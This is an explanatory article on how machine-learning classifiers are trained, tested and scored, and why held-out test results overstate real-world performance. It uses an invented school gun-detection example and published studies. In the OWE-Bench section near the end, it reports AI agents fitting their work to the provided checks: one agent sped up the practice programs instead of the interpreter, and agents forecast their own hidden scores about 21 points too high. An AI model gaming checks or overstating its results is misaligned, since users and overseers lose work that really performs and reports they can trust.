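# Why machine-learning systems that pass held-out tests still fail in real use

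## How a classifier is trained, tested and scored

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. An email service uses one to separate spam from ordinary mail, and a hospital may use one to pick out the X-rays that show a tumour. Developers build most classifiers today with machine learning. They have a program work out the sorting rule from examples that people have already sorted, rather than writing the rule themselves. Practitioners call the resulting program a model.

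Before a model goes into use, its developers usually measure it on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training and used only to estimate how often the finished model is wrong. The buyer sees the result as a few percentages. The model can do much worse than those percentages suggest in deployment, when it is used on real cases and its output affects what people or machines do. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, trace such failures to test procedures that do not reflect real conditions and to data problems that developers overlook.

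The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. The report covers general-purpose AI, such as chatbots that carry out many kinds of task, so its finding suggests, but does not prove, that single-purpose classifiers have a similar problem.

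### An invented example: cameras that look for guns

Every section uses the same fictional example. A company sells software that monitors a school's security cameras and alerts the front office when it detects a gun. The numbers are also made up, and are small enough for a reader to check the sums by hand.

The invented company owns 20,000 still images from security cameras. Half show a person with a gun, and the other half show harmless scenes, such as an empty corridor or a pupil holding a phone or an umbrella. Someone has looked at every image and labelled it "gun" or "no gun".

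### Learning from labelled examples

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The model is a long calculation that turns this grid into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "gun". The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights, which set how much each intermediate result counts towards the next. An image model can have millions of them. When a model is trained from scratch, its weights start out random, so its initial scores are worthless.

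Training changes the weights a little at a time. The program computes the score for a training image, compares it with the label, and measures the mismatch with a formula that practitioners call a loss function. Squared error is an easy one to follow. Write the label "gun" as 1 and "no gun" as 0. If an image with a gun gets a score of 0.3, the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The training algorithm then works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss shrinks, makes a small change, and goes on to more images. If the same image later gets a score of 0.6, its loss has fallen to (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Over many passes through the images, training pushes down the average loss across all N of them:

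average loss = (1/N) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(y_N, f(x_N))]

Here x is an image, y its label, f(x) the model's score and L the loss function. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) calls this average the empirical risk because it is calculated from the available examples, not from the whole population of cases the model will be used on.

Modern image models carry out the calculation in layers. Bengio and colleagues explain that the first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into complex patterns such as faces or objects. Training keeps whatever combination of patterns lowers the loss on the training images, and nobody tells the model which features to use, such as the barrel and grip of a pistol. Developers cannot simply read the resulting rule off millions of weights, so they judge a model mainly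 by its output on images whose labels they already know.

### Why the data fall into three parts

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that the model works, because a model with enough weights can nearly memorise those images and still do badly on new ones. Baygin and colleagues write that training performance cannot be used to estimate future performance because the model has already adapted to the training data. Developers therefore have to keep some images out of training.

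Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's online course on machine learning, explains why dividing the data into one part for training and one for testing is not enough. Developers rarely train a single model. They train one, look at its test result, change a setting and train again, many times. They never train the model on the test images, but each result reveals a little about those images and influences the developers' next choices. They end up with a model that suits the quirks of those particular images. Google compares this to a teacher "teaching to the test". The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes much of modern machine learning as a variant of trial and error, and quotes Duda and Hart's 1973 warning that "training on the testing data" often escapes attention until new test samples turn up.

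The usual remedy is a third part, the validation set, which absorbs the trial and error. The invented company divides its images like this:

| Part | Images (invented) | What the developers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 16,000 | Setting the weights |
| Validation set | 2,000 | Comparing candidate models, deciding when to stop training, choosing the threshold for an alarm |
| Test set | 2,000 | One final measurement of the finished model |

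Baygin and colleagues lay out a scheme in which developers may use the test images only to score the finished procedure. This restriction also covers routine preparation, so if the software corrects each image against an average brightness, developers must compute that average from the training images alone.

The labels on a data sheet don't reliably show whether a developer kept the test data out of development. Some writers swap the words "validation" and "test", and others use "validation" for any trial of a finished model on new data. A buyer can learn more by asking whether anyone changed anything after seeing results on the set. If so, it was development data, whatever its label. Some developers also merge the training and validation images after making their choices, then train the model a final time on the combined set. Baygin and colleagues accept this practice, but point out that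 nobody has independently assessed the retrained model unless another untouched test set exists.

There is no fixed ratio for dividing images between training and testing. Every image used for testing is one fewer for training, and Google asks only that the test set be large enough to give a statistically meaningful result. That result applies to the school only if the test images resemble the images its cameras will capture, an assumption the next section examines.

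### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score between 0 and 1 into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as an alarm. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, from the same course, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder. Raising the threshold to 0.95 means only the first goes there, though the filter's weights haven't changed.

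Raising the threshold generally cuts the number of false alarms, and it generally cuts the number of correct alarms as well. Suppose that the invented company tries three thresholds on its validation set, which contains 1,000 images with a gun and 1,000 without:

| Threshold (invented) | Guns found, of 1,000 | Guns missed | False alarms on 1,000 harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 983 | 17 | 64 |
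| 0.80 | 953 | 47 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 871 | 129 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 removes 55 false alarms but makes the model miss 30 more guns. Raising it again to 0.95 removes only 7 more false alarms and makes the model miss another 82 guns. The company settles on 0.80. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much harm a missed gun and a false alarm each do, which the table doesn't show and a later section discusses. Google warns that 0.5 may look like an intuitive threshold but works badly when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, or when one category is much rarer.

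The company now freezes the weights and the threshold together and runs the model on the test set, once.

### The four possible outcomes

Each test image either shows a gun or does not, and the model either raises an alarm or stays silent. That makes four possible outcomes. On the invented test set of 2,000 images, the model finds 950 of the 1,000 guns and raises 10 false alarms on the 1,000 harmless images:

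| | Gun in the image | No gun in the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm (true positive, TP): 950 | False alarm (false positive, FP): 10 | 960 |
| **No alarm** | Miss (false negative, FN): 50 | Correct silence (true negative, TN): 990 | 1,040 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Practitioners call this kind of table a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the model flagged what it is meant to detect, so a true positive can be very bad news. The layout varies between publications. Google puts the actual classes in the columns, as here, while Baygin and colleagues put them in the rows. A reader who doesn't check the headings may mistake misses for false alarms.

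### Accuracy, precision, recall and false-alarm rate

The percentages on a data sheet are ratios of these four counts. The formulas below for accuracy, precision and recall are standard, and Liu and colleagues also give them. The false-alarm rate is calculated similarly.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model gets right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 1,940 / 2,000 = 97% |
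| Precision | Share of the model's alarms that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 950 / 960 ≈ 99% |
| Recall | Share of real cases that the model reports | TP / (TP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that the model reports by mistake | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |

Medical papers usually use "sensitivity" for recall and "positive predictive value" for precision. They also report "specificity", which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, or 99% here.

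Most misreadings come from confusing the denominators. Recall divides by the number of images with a gun, the false-alarm rate by the number without one, and precision by the number of alarms, which come from both groups. In the invented test, the 10 false alarms are about 1% of the 960 alarms and exactly 1% of the 1,000 harmless images, so a careless reader could treat the two percentages as interchangeable. They are close only because half the test images show a gun. Where guns are rare, the two percentages differ widely, as the section on rare cases shows.

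Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so models that make very different mistakes can get the same score. On the same invented test set, one rival model might find all 1,000 guns but raise 60 false alarms, while another might raise no false alarms but miss 60 guns. Each would get 1,940 images right, making it 97% accurate, the same as the company's own model, but no school would regard the three as equivalent. Google advises using accuracy only in combination with other measures, and avoiding it where one category greatly outnumbers the other.

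Precision and recall are also informative only as a pair, measured at the same threshold and on the same test set, because a developer can raise either one by letting the other fall. A program that raises an alarm on every image has a recall of 100% but, on this test set, a precision of 50%. A program that raises one alarm, on the image it scores highest, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 0.1% if that image does show a gun.

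Some data sheets merge the pair into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The invented model's F1 score is 96.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls sharply when either is low. The program that raises only one alarm would score about 0.2%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a school may have good reason to weight them differently.

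Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which developers get by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Liu and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones across all thresholds. An area of 1 means that every image with a gun scored higher than every image without one, while random scores give about 0.5. The school will run the software at only one threshold, and it cannot work out from the area alone how many misses and false alarms to expect at that threshold.

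So the invented company can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, 95% recall and 99% precision. But a school board cannot tell from these figures how many alerts the front office will receive in a term, or how many of them will involve a gun. Later sections cover what else the figures leave out.

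## Testing on held-out data and what the score promises

The invented company tested its model on 2,000 images, but a school's cameras record far more every day. The advertised 97% accuracy is therefore an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Probability theory gives a limit on how far off such an estimate is likely to be, but only if the company drew the sample properly and kept it away from the developers.

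### The guarantee and its conditions

The measured error is the share of test cases that the model gets wrong, here 60 of 2,000, or 3%. The true error is the chance that the model gets wrong a case drawn at random from all those it will handle in use. Nobody can observe the true error directly.

The measured error is probably close to the true error if two conditions hold. First, each test case must be drawn independently and at random from the population of cases that arise in use. Second, the developers must have fixed the model, including its threshold, before the test cases could influence any of their choices. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write that the step from low test error to good performance on future cases "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

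An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 puts numbers on "probably close". For n test cases and any margin t:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that the test is off by t or more. To find the margin at 95% confidence, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) ≈ √(3.69 / 2n)

With 2,000 test cases, t is √(3.69 / 4,000), which is about 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

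| Test cases | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points |
| 2,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points |

"95% confidence" means that if the company drew many separate test sets of 2,000 images, at most one in twenty would give a score more than 3 points from the truth. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it works equally well for a model with ten weights or ten million. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of images, halving it takes four times as many images.

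Recall has a wider margin of error than accuracy because it is measured on only the 1,000 images that show a gun. By Hoeffding's bound, the invented model's measured recall of 95% is compatible with a true recall as low as about 91%. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible error rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Recht and colleagues use, takes the measured rate into account and is narrower when that rate is close to 0% or 100%. For the invented model, it gives a recall of roughly 93.5% to 96.3% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. A school at the top of the false-alarm range would get almost four times as many false alarms as a school at the bottom.

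### When 2,000 images are not 2,000 cases

Suppose the company took its 2,000 test images from 40 video clips, 50 frames from each. Frames from one clip show the same person in the same corridor under the same light, so the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If this always happened, the test would contain only 40 independent cases, and Hoeffding's margin would grow from 3 points to 21, though the data sheet would still list 2,000 test images.

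The invented test set also violates the other half of the sampling condition, because half its images show a gun and almost none of the school's will. The 97% accuracy is therefore not an estimate of accuracy at the school. Recall is measured only on gun images and the false-alarm rate only on harmless ones, so both can still apply to the school, but only if the company's images of each kind resemble the school's. Practitioners call a difference between the two sources of images distribution shift, which a later section covers.

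### Leakage

Developers can invalidate a held-out test score without deliberately training on the test set. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answer it should predict, created by how the data were collected, sampled or prepared. The model relies on this relationship during the test, but the relationship is absent in real use, so the test score is usually too high.

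Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that reported leakage errors in 17 fields, from medicine to computer security. The errors affected 294 published studies. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. They regard their count as a lower bound because most reviewers had read only the published articles, not the code. But they searched for papers that report faults, so a buyer cannot use the numbers to estimate what share of all models suffers from leakage.

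Their classification has eight types. The documented cases below come from the survey and the list, and the last column is invented.

| Type of leakage | Documented case | The same error in the school example |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | All 15 family-relations studies in one review | The company reports accuracy on its training images |
| Preparing training and test data together | A study of civil war filled gaps in both sets at once | The company makes extra copies of gun images before dividing the data, and copies land on both sides |
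| Choosing input features with the test data included | 48 of 71 clinical studies in one review | The company uses all 20,000 images to find out which features best predict the label |
| Duplicates | A toxicology study had the same items in both sets | One photograph sits in the collection under two file names |
| Features that the model should not have | A study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it | The model reads a guard's incident report, which exists only after the event |
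| Test data older than training data | 11 of 58 software-engineering studies in one review | The company trains on this year's footage and tests on last year's |
| Related cases on both sides | A study of tissue samples had the same patients in both sets | Frames from one video clip are in both sets |
| A biased choice of test cases | An autism study left out borderline cases | The company drops every image on which its labellers disagreed |

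Several of these errors look like sensible practice. For instance, dropping disputed images makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the images the model is most likely to get wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 studies on predicting civil wars, a field where political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Four of the studies compared the two approaches and claimed that the complex models were better, but all four had leaks. In one, the researchers had estimated missing values for the training and test data together, so the test data influenced the training data. Two others had wrongly reused a data set with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively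 better than logistic regression.

These studies had passed review at leading journals, and Princeton University notes that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. A buyer who reads only a data sheet has even less information. Kapoor and Narayanan propose 21 questions in which developers must argue that each type of leakage is absent, but an outsider needs the code and data to check the answers. Machine-learning competitions use a simpler safeguard, in which an impartial third party prepares the data and holds back the test set. A school could do the same by collecting its own test images and never giving them to the vendor.

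### Using one test set many times

Even a clean test set becomes less reliable if developers keep checking their models against it. This can happen even if nobody looks at the test images, as an extreme hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 programs that label the 2,000 test images by flipping a coin, and learns only each program's total score. Most of the scores fall between 48% and 52%. The programmer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, so that each one now matches the answer key slightly more than half the time. Then all 1,000 programs vote on each image. The majority vote gets about 71% of the test images right, because each score revealed a little about the answer key and the vote combines that information. It would get only 50% of new images right, because a coin flip contains no information about guns.

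*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) compares the problem to a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne. If they test enough colours, one will appear statistically significant by chance.

Even honest developers weaken a test's guarantee somewhat when they compare many candidates on it and keep the best. If they list k candidates before the test, Hoeffding's bound can still cover all of them at once, with 2k replacing the 2 in front of the exponential. With 2,000 test images, going from one candidate to 100 widens the margin from 3.0 to 4.6 points. If the developers instead design each new candidate after seeing the last one's score, this correction no longer applies, because different scores could have led them to a vast number of other models.

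### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many had expected for years that such reuse had spoiled the field's best-known tests. Recht and colleagues checked that year by building new tests.

The team followed the original procedure as closely as it could. It took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. It then showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, with instructions based on the original ones, and asked which photographs belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The team mixed in some of the original test images to see how often the same workers would choose those, then selected 10,000 new photographs that workers had chosen at similar rates.

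Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is at most 1 point at 95% confidence.

Reuse is an unlikely explanation too, because the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, the most recent models should have lost the most, having come out of the most tuning. They lost slightly less. The results lie close to a straight line:

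new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, while a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The 10-point lead becomes an 11-point lead, so the improvement on the old test carried over to the new one.

Recht and colleagues think their new photographs were slightly harder. To test this, they built two more sets from the same pool. When they kept only the photographs that workers had chosen most often, the models did about 2 points better than on the original test. With a looser rule, they did about 3 points worse. All three new sets had correct labels and average worker agreement above 70%, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest of the three. As the team acknowledges, reuse of the old test could still have inflated every model's score on it by roughly the same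 amount.

A buyer may find that rival products keep their ranking on new data even when their accuracy figures do not hold. The figures changed by 11 points or more even though the team was trying to keep everything the same.

### Kaggle competitions, and some newer warnings

Evidence from two image collections might not apply elsewhere. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a broader check. It splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public score after each submission, but see their private score only when the competition ends. If they have fitted their models to the public part, the private score should be lower than the public one.

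Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries, in a 2019 conference paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They found little sign of overfitting. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were nearly equal, and they typically differed by less than 1 point even among the top tenth of entries. Small gaps were still more frequent than chance alone would produce, so reusing the test data may have had some effect.

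The three competitions that stood out among the 34 accuracy competitions all had faulty tests. In one, the organisers had not divided the data into two comparable parts. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The third had a public test set of 90 cases, for which Hoeffding's margin is 14 points even if the set is used only once.

More recent writers disagree about how reassuring this is. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) accepts both 2019 results and says they deeply surprised its authors. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the site's competitions, warns that contestants can easily adapt to the public score. Its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps, so they show that large gaps occur, but not that they are common. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt,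 already mentions numerous posts on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores.

Small test sets that are reused for years are a clearer worry. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems, acknowledged a risk of this kind. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Hoeffding's margin on 100 tasks is about 14 points for a single system. For 10,000 systems at once, it is about 25 points, even if no contestant learned from earlier scores.

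The Kaggle result also may not apply to a company that owns its test images. Kaggle's contestants received one number per entry and never saw the labels. The invented company's developers could open every image that the model got wrong, notice that many show black umbrellas, and add images of umbrellas to the training set. The model might improve, but its next score on the same images would exaggerate the improvement. Recht and colleagues suggest that limited contact with the test set is one reason reuse has done so little harm, and these developers would have no such limit.

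### When the answer key is wrong

Hoeffding's bound applies to how often the model agrees with the labels. If some labels are wrong, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of that agreement, with the wrong labels still counted as correct.

Suppose that the invented model's true accuracy is 97%, that 2% of the test labels are wrong, and that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labellers' mistakes. The model then matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

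measured accuracy = 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 ≈ 95.1%

Labelling errors make the model's test score nearly 2 points lower than its true accuracy. A perfect model would score only 98%, and a developer who pushed the score above that would be training the model to repeat the errors.

The two kinds of mistake are often connected, because the same people label the training images and the test images. If they consistently label a holstered pistol "no gun", the model learns not to flag holstered pistols, and the test counts each miss as correct. The wrong labels then make the score too high. Some categories have no exact definition to settle how such images should be labelled, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet, so a school should ask for the labelling instructions as well as the score.

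Developers usually judge a program with automatic tests, which serve as an answer key. Each test supplies an input and checks the result. If a test requires results in alphabetical order when the task allowed any order, a correct program can fail it. The tests can also cover too little, so that a program passes all of them and still fails at its job.

### Cases the developer could see, and cases it could not

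AI agents now do much of this kind of development. They plan a task, write and run code, and revise their work with little human help. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 14 AI models on 26 long engineering tasks, with eight attempts per task. The tasks ranged from speeding up database software to designing an aircraft. In each one, the agent had examples, data or tests to work with, and the researchers then scored the result on hidden cases.

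On 21 of the tasks, the same finished work could be scored on both the provided and the hidden cases. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result.

The size of the gap depended partly on how the provided and hidden cases were related. On nine tasks, the researchers had drawn both sets the same way, which comes closest to the sampling condition in Hoeffding's bound. On five of those nine, the score on the provided cases exceeded the hidden score by at most 3.1 points, which Cole and colleagues compare to the small gaps on Kaggle. But the average gap over all nine was 10.6 points, so the other four must have averaged about 20. Drawing both sets the same way was therefore not enough to make the development score reliable. The agents had worked directly on the provided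 cases, which made them development data, like the invented company's validation set.

Where the hidden cases differed by design, the gap averaged 23.8 points, or 9.0 without two tasks in which scores on the provided cases were 67 to 70 points too high. One of these tasks was to detect worn bearings in machines that the agent had no data on, and the other was to fill cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. In the bearing task, every solution got a perfect score on the provided data, so the agent had no way to tell good solutions from bad ones.

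In one task, agents had to write a program that turns technical drawings into three-dimensional parts. The best attempt by Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. In another task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up an interpreter, the software that runs other programs. It sped up the practice programs instead and judged the interpreter's speed only on them. Across the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

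As with ImageNet, the models' ranking changed less than their scores. The 14 models ranked almost the same on the provided and hidden cases, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). Choosing the attempt with the best development score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points compared with choosing one at random. The agents' own forecasts of their hidden scores were much less reliable, averaging 21 points too high.

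These numbers come from unusually hard tasks, since the researchers rejected any task that leading models already did well, and most commercial classifiers do something much simpler. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues also gave agents an extra hour and told some of them to check every change against the provided cases. Those agents resubmitted their old work unchanged more often than the others (18% of the time against 3%), but their hidden scores were no better. In nearly nine out of ten runs where the hidden score fell, the score on the provided cases had stayed level or risen.

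## Reading precision and recall when real cases are rare

Suppose the invented company's test was sound, and its model has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate at the school. Its precision there will still be far below the advertised 99%, because precision also depends on what share of the images show a gun.

### Calculating precision from the base rate

The base rate is the share of all cases that contain the thing sought. Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, connects it to precision:

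P(gun | alarm) = P(alarm | gun) × P(gun) / P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance that an image shows a gun, given that the model has raised an alarm, which is precision. On the right, P(alarm | gun) is recall and P(gun) is the base rate. Alarms come from images with a gun and from harmless ones, so P(alarm) is the sum of the two:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

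On the test set the base rate is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005), or 99%. Now suppose the school's cameras produce a million images a year, 10 of which show a gun.

| Invented figures | Test set | One year at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a gun | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless images | 1,000 | 999,990 |
| Correct alarms (95% recall) | 950 | 9.5 |
| False alarms (1% false-alarm rate) | 10 | about 10,000 |
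| Precision | 99% | about 0.1% |

The weights and threshold are the same in both columns. Over a 180-day school year, the front office gets about 56 false alarms a day and, at best, a correct one every few weeks. The calculation counts images rather than the incidents the office has to deal with. One pupil carrying an umbrella down a corridor may set off dozens of alarms in a minute, and one gun may account for all ten gun images.

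The arithmetic is quicker with odds. Before an alarm, the odds that a school image contains a gun are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies them by recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, which raises them to about 1 to 1,050. On the test set, the same factor turned odds of 1 to 1 into 95 to 1. An alarm is therefore as informative at the school as it was on the test set, but the school's starting odds are much lower.

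A second check works the same way. If a guard looks at every alert, recognises 95% of the guns and mistakes 1% of the harmless images for guns, the odds improve by another factor of 95, to about 1 to 11, and precision rises to about 8%. This assumes that the guard's mistakes are independent of the model's, but an umbrella that the model mistakes for a rifle may well look like one to a person at a small screen.

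For half the alarms to be correct without a guard, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, roughly a thousandth of its present value. The company cannot demonstrate a rate that low with 1,000 harmless test images.

Accuracy doesn't help either, because the model gets 99% of the school's images right, while a program that never raises an alarm gets 99.999% right. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reject accuracy for rare cases for this reason in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*.

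### What precision and recall leave out

Neither precision nor recall counts the harmless images on which a system correctly raises no alarm. Suppose that software for detecting guns in images raises 100 alarms, of which 9 are correct, and misses one gun. Its precision is 9% and its recall is 90%, whether it examined a thousand images or a million. But it raised false alarms on 9% of the harmless images if it examined a thousand, and on only 0.009% if it examined a million, which is a far better result.

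Leaving out true negatives matters a good deal in medicine. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A true negative can spare a woman with a benign tumour an unnecessarily extensive operation. They accept that true negatives may hardly matter in some uses outside medicine.

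Precision and recall also count all errors of the same kind equally. Missing a pistol in a visiting police officer's holster lowers recall as much as missing an attacker's rifle. A false alarm that a clerk dismisses in two seconds lowers precision as much as one that brings armed police into a classroom. To weigh errors by their consequences, a school needs the expected cost, which the next section covers.

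### What F1 and the curves add

The F1 score can also be written in terms of the four counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

One miss (FN) and one false alarm (FP) have the same effect on F1, so a school that uses F1 to choose a product treats them as equally bad. F1 also changes with the base rate. The invented model's F1 is 96.9% on the test set and about 0.2% at the school. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should give its best expected score to a model that outputs the true probabilities, and it should either ignore the consequences of errors or weigh them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both.

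A curve covers all thresholds at once. The three that the invented company tried on its validation set give these points:

| Threshold (invented) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision, validation set | Precision, school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98.3% | 6.4% | 93.9% | 0.015% |
| 0.80 | 95.3% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.95 | 87.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.43% |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. Neither depends on the base rate, so the curve is the same for the validation set and the school if the images of each kind are similar in both. The school's precision-recall curve lies far below the company's because precision falls when real cases are rarer. Even at the highest threshold in the table, the school gets about 2,000 false alarms a year.

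The precision a model has to beat also depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random scores produce a precision equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on a balanced data set but about 0.09 where harmless cases outnumber real ones by ten to one. A buyer therefore cannot compare areas under precision-recall curves from data sets with different base rates. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of software that looks for a rare heart condition, gives the same warning and adds that a perfect ranking scores 1 at any base rate. Richardson and colleagues tried to correct the area by subtracting the random level or dividing by it, but neither worked because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each model's curve.

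Random guessing gives an average ROC area of 0.5 regardless of the base rate, but a single run can score far from that by chance. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 100 runs of random predictions at each of a range of base rates. The ROC area averaged 0.5 throughout, but a single run could score about 0.75.

Both areas depend only on the order in which the model ranks the cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the tumour model by 100 would change neither area. A woman at extremely high risk would then get a probability too low to justify extensive surgery.

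### The dispute over which curve suits rare cases

The usual advice is to prefer the precision-recall curve when real cases are rare. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's supporting example of 20 cases, precision falls from 60% to 33% when the number of positive cases drops from 10 to 5, while recall, accuracy and the false-alarm rate stay the same. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, likewise warns that the ROC area can be misleadingly high when negative cases dominate.

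The school example illustrates this concern. A model might rank nine of the ten guns above every harmless image and the tenth far down the list. If 100 harmless images then moved to the very top, the ROC area would fall by no more than about 0.0001, because they are a tiny share of the 999,990 harmless images. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, would fall from at least 0.90 to about 0.04. Anyone working through the alerts from the top would notice the change at once, because the first 100 would be false alarms.

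Richardson and colleagues think the usual advice rests on a misunderstanding. They simulated three models of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. As positives became rarer, the ROC areas stayed constant while the precision-recall areas changed drastically. At one point on one model's ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They argue that the ROC curve does not hide this drop, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the curve. For users who care mostly about the highest-scoring cases, they suggest measuring only the part of the ROC area where the false-alarm rate is low. Van Calster and colleagues object that the lowest acceptable performance depends on the base rate, so a fixed cut-off is not based on the consequences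 of a decision.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and prove what separates the two areas. Take the score t of each gun image in turn and treat it as the threshold. Write FAR(t) for the false-alarm rate at that threshold and A(t) for the share of all images that score above it. Then:

ROC area = 1 − average of FAR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of [FAR(t) / A(t)]

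An ROC area of 0.99 thus means that, on average, 1% of the harmless images score higher than a gun image, which is about 10,000 images at the school. The formula for the precision-recall area divides by A(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count more than those further down.

A ranking of ten images shows the effect. From the highest score to the lowest, with G for a gun and H for a harmless image:

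H G H H H H H G H H

A developer could swap the first H with the G below it, or swap the second G with the H above it. Either swap raises the ROC area from 0.56 to 0.63. Average precision rises from 0.38 to 0.63 after the swap at the top, but only to 0.39 after the one lower down. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. They conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter in use, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer precision-recall.

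They recommend the ROC area for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for early cancer screening, where missing a case does serious harm and low-scoring patients matter. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive, as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising drug molecules.

They also warn that maximising the precision-recall area can be unfair when real cases are much rarer in one group than in another, because it tends to improve the model for the group where they are more common. In one simulation, with base rates of 5% and 1%, it made the ranking worse for the group with the 1% rate. The evidence from four real data sets was weaker, and the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were close. The proof also assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right for the group with the lower base rate.

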